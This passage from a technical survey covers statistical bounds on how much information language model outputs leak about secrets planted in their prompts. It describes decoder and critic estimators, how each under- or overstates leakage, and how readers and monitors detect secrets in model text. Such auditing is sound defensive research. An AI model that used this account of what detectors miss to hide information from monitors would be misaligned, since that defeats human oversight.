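Grok 4 shows how large this effect can be. A decoder that guessed 94.5% of digits correctly, gave each guess a probability of 94.5%, and spread the rest evenly over the other nine digits would have a loss of 0.48 bits per digit. Its floor would be 5.7 bits, four times the 1.43 in the table. For Opus, making no mistakes on about 100 test secrets is compatible with a true error rate of 3%. At that rate, a decoder that gave its guess a probability of 97% would have a floor of 6.25 bits. Recalibrating on validation data would therefore probably have brought these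 floors much closer to what the accuracies imply.

### How far these floors can be trusted

Miscalibration makes the floors too low, but selecting the best result raises them. For each model and secret length, Fairoze and colleagues chose the prompt, decoder and number of answers that showed the most leakage. With only about 100 test secrets, the highest score is partly due to luck. The selected decoder may also have used several answers about the same secret, so the figures don't measure leakage per answer.

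The paper also reports results for a single type of decoder, averaged over three runs. For Opus, the log loss is about 4.2 bits, which gives a floor of 2.4 bits instead of 4.58. The difference between the two settings could reflect easier prompts, more answers, better decoders or luck. A decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and tested on Opus's still had a log loss of 4.9 bits, which gives a floor of 1.7 bits. This floor is just as valid, because the bound doesn't depend on where the decoder came from.

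Because every two-digit number in the test set also occurred in training, the floors apply only to an observer who already has sample answers for nearly every possible secret.

The learning curves, which plot a decoder's performance against the number of training secrets, level off at 200 to 400 secrets for the models that leak most. Only 100 two-digit numbers exist, so these counts must include repeats. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, accuracy stayed at chance however much data the decoder had. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that the outputs, not the amount of data, limit the result. That conclusion is too strong for the two resistant models, because a flat curve shows only that more data of the same kind doesn't help this decoder. Another decoder could still find something. The best cases they report for the two models at this length, 0.02 and 0.12 bits, are slightly above zero, and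 they describe both models as leaking a little.

In the test where a decoder for GPT-5.4 nano scored below chance on ten held-out secrets, the decoder's log loss was between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, which puts the lower bound on leakage between −4.0 and −4.9 bits. This score is compatible with any amount of leakage, including none. Fairoze and colleagues call the model "anti-informative", but a confident but wrong decoder would also explain the score.

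To check that training did not create the signal, they also trained each decoder on the same answers with the secrets shuffled. These decoders had an advantage of at most 0.02 over chance. This rules out a scoring procedure that rewards noise, but not a shortcut tied to the true secrets, such as the order in which the answers arrived, because shuffling breaks that link too. The control measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how much error to expect in a figure given in bits.

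### Trained readers and prompted judges

Many privacy tests ask a language model to judge whether a text reveals something. Fairoze and colleagues compared such a judge with a trained reader on a more realistic target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of stored facts about one user, such as health conditions or financial events, and had it do routine writing tasks. The reader had to tell from the resulting text whether a particular fact had been in the prompt.

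The judge was DeepSeek-R1, prompted to look for explicit repetition of the fact. The trained reader was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each was scored by its advantage, which is the share of present facts it detects minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reports. The trained reader scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058. If half of the facts were present, the trained reader's guesses carry about 0.075 bits per fact and the judge's about 0.013.

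Part of this difference comes from the threshold each reader uses to call a fact present. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.4% of absent facts and caught 8.2% of present ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained reader caught 14.0%, 1.7 times as many. The judge also had a narrower task, since it checked only whether the text repeated a fact. In one email about productivity at work, both readers detected a fact about leave for court appearances, which the email mentioned. Only the trained reader detected that the prompt also listed books about adoption, which the email did not discuss.

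An untrained reader can still produce a valid bound if it gives probabilities. Avsian and Heck asked three models to choose among lettered candidate words and used the probability each model assigned to each letter. The readers ranked the message writers in much the same order, but their leakage scores for the same writer had an average standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points. Their probabilities also matched the spread of human guesses only loosely (a correlation of 0.39). Fitting a temperature to a few hundred solved examples would be a simple way to tighten the bound without training a reader.

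### Leakage relative to a class of readers

So far the decoder's figure has served as an imperfect estimate of mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, treat what a limited reader can extract as a quantity in its own right. They start from a class of decoders V, for example all versions of a given network. The usable information that Z gives about T, also called V-information, is

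$$I_V(Z\to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T\mid Z),$$

where H_V(T|Z) is the lowest log loss that any decoder in the class can achieve with the output, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. The definition requires that the class include decoders that ignore the output, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, it equals mutual information.

Their main example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. A language model without the key learns almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't create mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two by noting that processing only makes existing information easier to use. Encryption is an extreme case, but *Bridging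 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that any highly nonlinear encoding can have the same effect.

If the class can express the true distribution of T, the three quantities fall in order:

$$H(T)-L(q) \;\le\; I_V(Z\to T) \;\le\; I(Z;T).$$

The condition matters because the usable information can otherwise exceed the target's entropy. Suppose every decoder in the class always puts 90% probability on one value of a fair bit, whether or not it sees the output. When the output reveals the bit, the best decoder's log loss is 0.15 bits. Without the output, its loss is 1.74 bits because half of its confident guesses are wrong. The usable information is then 1.58 bits, although the target has only 1 bit of entropy. Auditors who know the true H(T) can avoid this error by subtracting the decoder's log loss from H(T) instead of from the loss of a second network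 trained without the outputs.

The definition also has a version for single samples, which is the log probability the decoder gives the true value with the output minus the log probability it gives without the output. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this value can be negative, when the decoder would have done better to ignore the output. The gain of 0.678 bits and the loss of 1.322 bits in the one-bit example are two such values. An auditor can use them to find the outputs that reveal the most, but a single high value does not measure the average leakage.

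Another test by Fairoze and colleagues shows how much the class of reader matters. They planted a single digit, collected answers to 178 real user requests, and gave the answers to four simple readers, each using one kind of feature. The table shows how often each reader identified the digit correctly in 80 held-out trials, where chance is 10%.

| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
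|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the text | 16.3% | 70.0% | 18.8% |
| Response length | 53.8% | 57.5% | 41.3% |
| Writing style | 33.8% | 38.8% | 12.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

A decoder that counts digits would show Gemini leaking by far the most of the three models and Opus leaking little. A decoder that uses sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, would show the opposite. Each result would be correct about the information that type of decoder can use, but neither would establish which model has the higher mutual information.

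Usable information is the right quantity to measure when the goal is to find out what a specific kind of observer can learn. For example, a company may want to know what a competitor could learn with a small open model and a few thousand sample answers, or whether a monitor it plans to deploy can read a certain attribute from a model's reasoning. In these cases, information that no such observer can extract is irrelevant. Usable information is also a fair basis for comparing two versions of a model, if the change has not just moved the information into a feature that the chosen observers don't use. Researchers who test chips for leaks use a closely related measure called perceived information.

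Even for a fixed class, a trained decoder gives only a floor on usable information, because training may miss the best decoder in the class. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that works in both directions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information computed from N samples, using the best decoders in the class for those samples, differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} \text{ nats},$$

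where the Rademacher complexity 𝔑_N measures how well the class can fit random noise and B limits the size of the log probabilities. With 800 training secrets and no probability below 0.001, the second term alone is about 1.9 bits at 95% confidence. The complexity term comes on top of that and is hard to control for a network with a billion parameters. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for simple classes, such as linear readers of a few chosen features.

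Usable information is the wrong quantity for guaranteeing that outputs are safe to publish, because the relevant class of readers includes models that do not exist yet. Anyone can store published text and analyze it years later with a stronger model.

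## Bounding leakage with a critic that scores pairs

The decoder bound works well for planted digits because their entropy H(T) is known. It is harder to use when the target is, for example, a doctor's note in the prompt of a model that drafts appointment letters. A fine-tuned language model could assign the note a probability word by word, but nobody knows the entropy of doctors' notes, and an auditor who overestimates it will report leakage that isn't there. Continuous targets, such as a salary or a location, have the same problem, and they also require the decoder to output a probability density instead of a list of probabilities.

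A critic lets the auditor bound leakage without knowing the target's entropy, H(T). It gives each pair of output and target a score, f(z,t), and the auditor needs only samples of outputs with their targets.

### True pairs and shuffled pairs

The auditor forms true pairs by matching each output with its own target, and shuffled pairs by reassigning the targets at random. The auditor then trains the critic to maximize an objective that increases with the scores of true pairs and decreases with the scores of shuffled pairs. The leakage estimate is the value of this objective on held-out pairs.

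What the critic has to learn is the density ratio

$$r(z,t) = \frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)},$$

which is how many times more often a pair occurs among true pairs than among shuffled ones. Mutual information is the average of ln r over true pairs, in nats. In the one-bit example, r is 1.6 when the feature matches the flag and 0.4 when it doesn't. Half of all shuffled pairs match, so over shuffled pairs the ratio averages (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. This average is 1 in every problem, whatever the leakage.

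Randomly reassigning targets will sometimes pair an output with the right target by chance, and those pairs must be kept. An auditor who filters them out is no longer measuring mutual information. In the one-bit example, the feature would match the flag in 80% of true pairs and in 20% of the reassigned pairs that remain. A perfect critic would then give an estimate of 0.8 log₂ 4 + 0.2 log₂ ¼ = 1.2 bits, more than the flag's entropy of 1 bit.

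If the prompts depend on the target, the auditor should swap targets only among samples with the same prompt X, to measure I(Z;T|X). Otherwise the estimate also includes what the prompts reveal about the target.

### Removing the entropy from the decoder bound

Poole and colleagues derive the critic bounds by turning a critic into a decoder:

$$q(t|z) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{f(z,t)}}{N(z)}, \qquad N(z) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t)}\big[e^{f(z,t)}\big].$$

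Dividing by N(z) makes the probabilities sum to 1. When this decoder goes into the bound H(T) − L(q), the average of ln p(t) equals −H(T) and cancels the entropy, which leaves

$$I(Z;T) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f(z,t)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\ln N(z)].$$

The inequality holds for any critic, because any critic defines a decoder in this way. But ln N(z) is hard to compute, because it requires an average over all possible targets for each output. If the target has few possible values, the auditor can compute that average exactly, and the critic is then a decoder. For other targets, the auditor has to replace ln N(z) with a quantity they can estimate from samples. Donsker–Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE are three ways to do this.

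### Donsker–Varadhan and MINE

An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Replacing the average of ln N(z) with the logarithm of its average therefore gives a slightly lower bound, named after the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan:

$$I_{DV} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

The ideal critic is ln r plus any constant, because adding a constant to every score raises both terms equally.

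Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, trained neural networks to maximise this expression, a method known as MINE. In one training step, the auditor might draw 32 true pairs, shuffle their targets to make 32 shuffled pairs, and score all 64. The objective is the mean score of the true pairs minus the logarithm of the mean of e^f over the shuffled pairs. The auditor then changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that increases the objective.

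That direction is biased when it comes from a small batch, because the gradient of the second term is a ratio of two averages. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the denominator with a running average over recent batches. Poole and colleagues later showed that this fix gives the exact gradient of another lower bound, which uses the inequality

$$\ln N \le \frac{N}{a} + \ln a - 1$$

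with a set to the running average. They recommend reporting that bound. The Donsker–Varadhan value computed from a batch is not a lower bound, since it comes out too high on average.

### NWJ

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, introduced the approach behind the bound known by their initials. Setting a to the constant e in the inequality above gives ln N ≤ N/e, and so

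$$I_{NWJ} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f] - \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

This formula contains only plain averages, so for a fixed critic the estimate from held-out samples is correct on average. But its value never exceeds the Donsker–Varadhan value for the same critic, as Belghazi and colleagues note. The critic also has to get the additive constant right, because the only ideal critic is 1 + ln r.

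In the one-bit example, this critic scores a match 1 + ln 1.6 = 1.470 and a mismatch 1 + ln 0.4 = 0.084. The true pairs average

$$0.8\times1.470 + 0.2\times0.084 = 1.193.$$

Dividing e^f by e gives the density ratio, which averages 1 over shuffled pairs. The bound is therefore 1.193 − 1 = 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits, which equals the full leakage.

Leaving out the 1 and using ln r as the critic gives 0.193 − 0.368 = −0.175 nats, although the critic ranks every pair correctly. The Donsker–Varadhan bound would still give 0.193 nats. Overconfidence also lowers the bound, by as much as it does with a decoder. A critic based on ratios of 1.98 and 0.02, which correspond to 99% confidence, gives −0.340 bits, the same as the decoder with that confidence.

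A training step uses the same true and shuffled pairs as MINE but subtracts the mean of e^f divided by e. Its gradient needs no correction. However, Poole and colleagues found that training this way can be unstable, because the exponential lets one shuffled pair with a high score dominate the batch. They instead train the critic as an ordinary classifier that tells true pairs from shuffled ones. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's log odds estimate ln r. Adding 1 to the log odds gives a critic for the NWJ formula, which is a valid lower bound for any critic.

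### InfoNCE

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE as a way to train networks on unlabelled data. It turns a batch of K true pairs into a matching test, in which the critic has to find each output's own target among the K targets in the batch:

$$I_{NCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(z_i,t_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_i,t_j)}}\right].$$

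This equals ln K minus the log loss on the matching test. The original argument that it is a lower bound on mutual information used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first proof.

In one training step with 32 pairs, the critic scores each output against all 32 targets. A softmax turns each output's scores into probabilities, and the auditor adjusts the critic's weights to lower the log loss on the true targets. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that this is the standard loss for classifiers, so existing training code works unchanged.

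The ideal critic is ln r plus any function of the output alone, since such a function shifts the scores of all K candidates equally. An auditor who can run the model that wrote the outputs can therefore use ln p(z|t), the log probability of the output under a prompt that contains target t, instead of training a critic. It differs from ln r only by ln p(z), which is the same for every candidate.

A joint critic, which reads the output and target together, needs one pass through the network for every combination, so 32 pairs take 1,024 passes. A separable critic turns outputs and targets into vectors separately and compares them with a dot product, so it needs only 64. Poole and colleagues found that joint critics did better than separable ones with NWJ, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice.

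### The log K ceiling

The score of the true target appears in both the numerator and the sum in the denominator, so the fraction in the InfoNCE formula can't exceed K, and the estimate therefore can't exceed log K, however much leaks. With K = 32 pairs, the limit is 5 bits. A six-digit secret has 19.9 bits of entropy, so outputs that reveal it completely would still give an estimate of 5 bits or less, the same as outputs that reveal far less.

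An auditor who gets a reading close to log K should therefore rerun the estimate with a larger batch. The critic doesn't need retraining because, as Poole and colleagues point out, the ideal critic is the same for every batch size. An auditor can thus train with small batches and compute the final estimate with large ones. But reaching 19.9 bits takes at least a million pairs, and so a trillion scores. Even then, chance duplicates among the targets would limit the reading to about 19.1 bits.

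Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the estimate also falls short when the true value is below the ceiling. In the one-bit example with two pairs in a batch, the two targets are the same half of the time, and the matching test then gives no information. The InfoNCE estimate is therefore 0.139 bits, half the true figure. With 32 pairs, it is 0.270 bits.

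A fully leaked secret with four equally likely values, or 2 bits, shows the same effect. The score for an output is log₂(K/m), where m is the number of targets in the batch that equal the true one. This averages 1.32 bits with 4 pairs and 1.97 with 64. (Ryu and colleagues publish a formula for the highest value InfoNCE can reach, which gives 1.19 and 1.93 bits for these cases. The example exceeds both, so the formula can't hold in general, although their point that InfoNCE falls short at every finite batch size is correct.)

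### Why the other two bounds become noisy

Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ have no such ceiling, but both depend on an average of e^f over shuffled pairs, which becomes very noisy when a lot leaks. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved a minimum for this noise. With an ideal critic, the quantity being averaged is the density ratio r, up to a constant factor, and its variance over shuffled pairs is

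$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shuf}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[r] - 1 \ge e^{I} - 1,$$

with the leakage I in nats. The middle step works because weighting shuffled pairs by r gives the distribution of true pairs. The inequality holds because the average of r is at least the exponential of the average of ln r. With I in bits, the minimum is 2^I − 1, so it roughly doubles with each extra bit of leakage. Averaging over n independent shuffled pairs divides the variance by n.

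A fully leaked secret with M equally likely values has exactly this minimum variance. A shuffled pair matches by chance with probability 1/M, in which case r = M, and otherwise r = 0. The variance of r is therefore M²/M − 1 = M − 1. For a two-digit secret, M is 100, and the average of r over 32 shuffled pairs has a standard deviation of √(99/32), or about 1.8, which is larger than its expected value of 1.

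The table shows the values an auditor with a perfect critic would get from the NWJ bound in this case, where the true value is 6.64 bits.

| Accidental matches in 32 shuffled pairs | Probability | Average of r | NWJ estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0 | 8.09 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 3.13 | 3.58 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 6.25 | −0.93 |

The estimates average 6.64 bits over many batches, but no single batch's estimate is close to that. In nearly three quarters of batches, the estimated leakage exceeds the secret's entropy. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is infinite in those batches because it takes the logarithm of zero. A trained critic gives mismatched pairs a small positive ratio instead of zero, so its estimate is finite but can still be far too high.

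Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 9,900 independent shuffled pairs for the two-digit secret and about 100 million for a six-digit one. An auditor can form 9,900 shuffled pairs from 100 samples by pairing each output with every other sample's target. But these pairs reuse the same outputs and targets, so they reduce the standard deviation less than 9,900 independent pairs would.

Song and Ermon saw the same growth when they trained critics with batches of 64 on correlated Gaussian variables. As the true information rose from 2 to 10 nats, the variance of the NWJ estimate rose from 0.06 to 99. (The 99 is only a rough figure, because the published mean squared error at 10 nats is 28.4, and it should not be below the variance.) The InfoNCE estimate had almost no variance at 10 nats but was 5.9 nats too low. InfoNCE needs a batch of around e^I pairs to avoid a large error, so the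 required batch size also grows exponentially with the leakage.

A decoder avoids both problems because its probabilities sum to 1 for each output. The ratio q(t|z)/p(t) therefore averages exactly 1 over shuffled pairs, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate that average. This makes a decoder the better choice for a secret made of digits, even when a critic would work.

### Interpolated bounds

Poole and colleagues combine NWJ and InfoNCE in a family of bounds that trade noise against the ceiling. The auditor chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and estimates N(z) as a mixture:

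$$a(z) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z,t_j)} + (1-\alpha)\,g(z).$$

The average over the batch is the one InfoNCE uses, and g(z) is a second network's estimate of N(z) from the output alone. The bound is

$$I_\alpha = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(z,t)}}{a(z)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}\left[\frac{e^{f(z,t)}}{a(z)}\right].$$

In the first average, the output's own target is among the K targets in the mixture. In the second, the output comes from a separate sample, unrelated to all of them. Setting α = 1 gives InfoNCE, and α = 0 gives NWJ with a learned adjustment to the critic. The ceiling rises from log K to log(K/α). With 32 pairs and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 11.6 bits instead of 5.

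The interpolated bound is valid for any α, so an auditor can choose α on validation data and then compute the bound on held-out data. The best α depends on the batch size and on the true leakage, which the auditor doesn't know. A very small α brings back the noise. With 32 pairs, α would have to be about 0.00003 to fit a six-digit secret under the ceiling, and the bound would then be almost the same as NWJ.

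### A comparison with known answers

Poole and colleagues tested the bounds on two sets of 20 Gaussian variables, in which each variable in one set has correlation ρ with its partner in the other. The true information is −10 ln(1 − ρ²) nats, which they could set to any value by choosing ρ. They tried many network designs and learning rates, with batches of 64 to 512, and reported the best result for each bound. The first four rows below use the plain variables. In the last four, they mixed one set of variables linearly and cubed the results, which leaves the information unchanged but makes the relationship harder to learn. All figures are in nats (10 nats is 14.4 bits).

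| Bound | True value 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| InfoNCE | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| NWJ | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| NWJ, critic trained as classifier | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Interpolated, cubed | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| InfoNCE, cubed | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| NWJ, cubed | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
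| NWJ, classifier, cubed | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The interpolated bound matches or beats the others in every column. InfoNCE does equally well at 2 nats but levels off near its ceiling of 6.2 nats for a batch of 512. Training the critic as a classifier gives lower estimates than training it on the NWJ objective when leakage is low, and higher ones at 10 nats.

These conditions are favourable because the critics trained on unlimited fresh samples and so could not memorise their training data, whereas a leakage audit may have only a few hundred secrets. The table also gives only the best estimates, not their spread. Poole and colleagues conclude that none of the methods gives estimates with both low noise and low error when the information is large and the batch is small.

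Another experiment gave the critic the exact conditional distribution of one set of variables given the other. An auditor would have the equivalent if they could compute the probability of a text under each candidate secret. InfoNCE still reached only 4.8 nats when the true value was 10, because a perfect critic doesn't raise the highest value it can reach. A version of NWJ reached 10.0, but it only had to learn the overall distribution of the outputs, which is easy for Gaussian variables and much harder for text.

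### Clipping, and limiting the critic

Song and Ermon's own remedy, SMILE, limits how much any one shuffled pair can contribute to the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

$$I_{SMILE} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}\big[\mathrm{clip}(e^{f},\, e^{-\tau},\, e^{\tau})\big].$$

Clipping replaces values of e^f above e^τ with e^τ and values below e^{−τ} with e^{−τ}. In a Gaussian test at 10 nats, clipping with τ = 1 cut the variance to 0.34 and the error to 0.03 nats. With one set of variables cubed, the error was 2.16 nats, less than half of NWJ's 4.70.

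But with clipping, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The "LE" in the name stands for "lower-bound estimator", and the paper puts "lower-bound" in quotation marks. For the fully leaked two-digit secret, with a perfect critic and τ = 1, an accidental match has r = 100 but counts as 2.72, and a mismatch has r = 0 but counts as 0.37. The shuffled average drops from 1 to 0.39, which raises the estimate to 8.0 bits, though the secret has only 6.64 bits of entropy. More data won't remove this excess because it comes from clipping, not sampling noise.

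Clipping the scores in both terms would keep the bound valid, because a critic with clipped scores is still a critic. But if all scores lie between −τ and τ, the Donsker–Varadhan value can't exceed 2τ nats. With τ = 1, the value for the two-digit secret would be 2.8 bits.

Sreekar, Tiwari and Namboodiri (2020), in *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information*, restrict the critic to a small network with cosine units and penalize its complexity, which lowers the variance of NWJ, MINE and SMILE estimates. The NWJ estimate remains a valid bound, but a critic that is too simple will miss information. Their analysis also shows why large leakage is hard to certify. If scores lie between −M and M, their bound on the error of the Donsker–Varadhan estimate includes terms that grow with e^{2M}. Reporting the 13.8 nats of a six-digit secret requires M of at least 6.9, which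 makes e^{2M} about a million.

### Averaging the log ratio directly

Another option is the plug-in estimate, which drops the shuffled term and averages the critic's estimate of ln r over true pairs. An InfoNCE critic isn't suitable for this, because its scores may include an arbitrary function of the output.

Ryu and colleagues fix this by adding the answer "none of these" to the matching test, which is correct for some batches. To use this answer correctly, the critic has to learn how large the ratio is, not just which candidate has the largest. They tested the method on Gaussian variables, images of digits and numerical summaries of film reviews, with 2 to 10 bits of true information and batches of 64. Their estimates were closer to the truth than those of the existing methods they compared.

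But a plug-in estimate is not a lower bound. If the critic mistakenly doubles every ratio, the estimate rises by exactly 1 bit, and the formula has no term for shuffled pairs to offset the increase. An auditor can get a valid bound by putting the same critic into the NWJ formula, but the NWJ estimate is noisy.

### Chains of intermediate distributions

When true and shuffled pairs differ greatly, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and find that it appears when the divergence exceeds about 20 nats, or 29 bits. They show that it can arise from limited data alone. Using 10,000 samples, they compared a Gaussian of width 1 with one a million times narrower. Their classifier had one adjustable parameter and could represent the true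 ratio, but the parameter value that best fitted the samples was far from the correct one.

Their solution is to change true pairs into shuffled pairs gradually and train a classifier for each step. The density ratio is then a product:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m} = \frac{p_0}{p_1}\times\frac{p_1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

Here p₀ is the distribution of true pairs, p_m is the distribution of shuffled pairs, and the others are intermediate distributions. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues replace the target piece by piece. With a six-digit secret, the first intermediate dataset would have one digit from another sample's secret, the second would have two, and so on. If the output reveals the whole secret, each step's ratio is either 10 or 0 and has a variance of 9, compared with 999,999 for the ratio between true and shuffled pairs.

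Rhodes and colleagues report accurate estimates above 30 nats. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a later version that takes the number of steps to infinity. Foresti and colleagues point out that designing the intermediate distributions is not trivial and that the method needs more computation.

The method also loses the guarantee of a lower bound. Each classifier is trained on two neighbouring datasets, but the final estimate applies all of them to true pairs, which most were not trained on. Rhodes and colleagues found no harm from this in their experiments but call for further analysis. If one classifier overstates its ratio, the total rises, and no other term corrects the error. Putting the combined ratio into the NWJ formula would restore the guarantee, but the estimate would be noisy again.

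If a target consists of independent parts, an auditor can add lower bounds on the leakage about each part given the parts before it. The result is a valid lower bound because the leakage about the whole target is the sum of these terms. For a fully leaked six-digit secret, InfoNCE with 32 pairs gives 3.10 of the 3.32 bits for each digit, or 18.6 bits in total, compared with at most 5 bits when it is applied to the whole secret at once. The critic for each digit has to read the earlier digits along with the output. This method is harder to use when the parts depend on one another, as the sentences of a note do, because the shuffled sentence has to come from another note with the same earlier sentences, and such notes rarely exist.

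### Matching the bound to the target

The ranges in the table are rough and assume a well-trained critic. The NWJ range also assumes about 10,000 shuffled pairs. If the auditor can't guess the leakage in advance, InfoNCE is a sensible first measurement, because a reading near its ceiling shows that the auditor needs a different method or a larger batch.

| Target | Expected leakage | Method | Valid lower bound with exact averages? |
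|---|---|---|---|
| Short list or digits, known H(T) | Any | Decoder | Yes |
| Free text, continuous, or unknown H(T) | Up to about 5 bits | NWJ, critic trained as classifier | Yes |
| Free text, continuous, or unknown H(T) | At least 3 bits below log₂ K | InfoNCE | Yes |
| Free text, continuous, or unknown H(T) | Near or moderately above log₂ K | Interpolated bound | Yes |
| Several independent parts | Large in total, small for each part | InfoNCE on each part, then add | Yes |
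| Long text or many continuous values | Above about 29 bits | Chain of intermediate distributions | No, an estimate only |

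## Training the critic and testing it on known answers

Every bound in the table above assumes a well-trained critic. An auditor can't verify this from real outputs alone, because a low reading looks the same whether the critic missed the information or the model never revealed it. Careful training makes the critic less likely to miss information, and tests on data with a known answer show how much it still misses. Most of this section applies to decoders as well as to critics that score pairs.

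### One network or two encoders

A joint critic reads an output and a target together, whereas separate encoders turn each into a vector before comparing them. The choice matters most when the target is long. Suppose the target is a doctor's note, and the model's letter reflects one detail of it, such as a new allergy. A joint critic can compare that detail directly with the letter, but a separate encoder has to fit every detail of the note that any letter might reflect into one vector.

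But joint critics need far more computation. Even with 28-by-28-pixel images, Foresti and colleagues could not finish InfoNCE runs with a joint critic in the time they allowed. They recommend compressing the data first or using separate encoders. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, also start with separate encoders and use joint critics only when samples are large and computation is ample.

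With separate encoders, the auditor has to choose the vectors' length. In their main test, Abdelaleem and colleagues took ten pairs of correlated numbers that shared 4 bits in total, then passed each side through a fixed random network that turned its ten numbers into 500. The critic recovered all 4 bits only if its vectors had at least ten entries. An auditor who doesn't know the right length can increase it until the estimate stops rising.

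### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A few hundred secrets are too few to train a text encoder from scratch, so an auditor would normally start from a pretrained language model. Freezing the model and training a small network on the vectors it produces takes the least compute. The auditor can also insert small trainable layers into the model or fine-tune all its weights. Training more weights lets the critic learn more kinds of clue, but also makes it easier for the critic to memorise the training pairs.

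Abdelaleem and colleagues compared a frozen image network with the same network trained from scratch, using pairs of noisy photographs that shared only their class, such as "ship" or "frog". With the frozen network, the estimate settled quickly, at about 3 bits for a dataset with 10 classes and about 4 bits for one with 100. When they trained the network from scratch, the estimate was still rising at around 100,000 pairs.

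The frozen network computes its vectors from the images, so by the data processing inequality, the images contain at least as much information as the vectors and may contain more. The paper treats the network's result as an empirical upper bound on the information in the images, but it need not be one. The result is 2.6 bits below the 6.6-bit entropy of 100 classes. Some of those 2.6 bits may be absent from the images because the classes look alike, as the paper argues, and the network may have discarded some.

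Foresti and colleagues also found that the estimates are more accurate on compressed data. On vectors from an image network, the three variational estimators (Donsker–Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE) were off by at most 0.05 nats for true values up to 2.3. On raw images of handwritten digits, where the true value was 2.3 nats, Donsker–Varadhan was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. On raw colour photographs, the estimators failed completely.

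A general-purpose text encoder may be less suited to detecting leaks than these networks were to recognizing image classes. In Fairoze and colleagues' test with a single planted digit, a critic built on sentence embeddings alone would have found almost nothing in Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, although the digits in the text often revealed the secret. A frozen encoder is therefore a sensible first measurement when secrets are scarce, but if the reading is low, the auditor should try fine-tuning or adding simple features such as length and digit counts. Each critic gives a valid lower bound, so the auditor can pick the best one on validation data and score it on held-out data.

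### Outputs longer than the critic can read

Encoders accept a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the limit is 512 and a model's reasoning runs to 3,000, the critic receives only about a sixth of it. Cutting the text can't add information about the target, so the bound stays valid, but the critic can't use any clues after the cut.

The cut can also distort comparisons between models. If a new version writes longer reasoning, the clues may move past the cut, so leakage appears to fall even though the full text reveals as much as before.

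One solution is to split the text into chunks, encode each chunk, and train a small network to combine the vectors. Adding the chunks' log density ratios instead is risky because the chunks may repeat the same evidence. If two chunks repeat the one feature that matches the flag 80% of the time, adding their log ratios turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. The critic becomes overconfident, and the bound drops from 0.278 to 0.11 bits.

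The auditor can test whether text length affects the estimate by training critics on the first quarter, the first half and all of the text that the encoder can read. If the estimate is still rising at the encoder's limit, the rest of the text probably contains more information about the target. This test can miss clues that appear only in a conclusion, so the auditor needs to check the end of the text separately.

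### Forming the shuffled pairs

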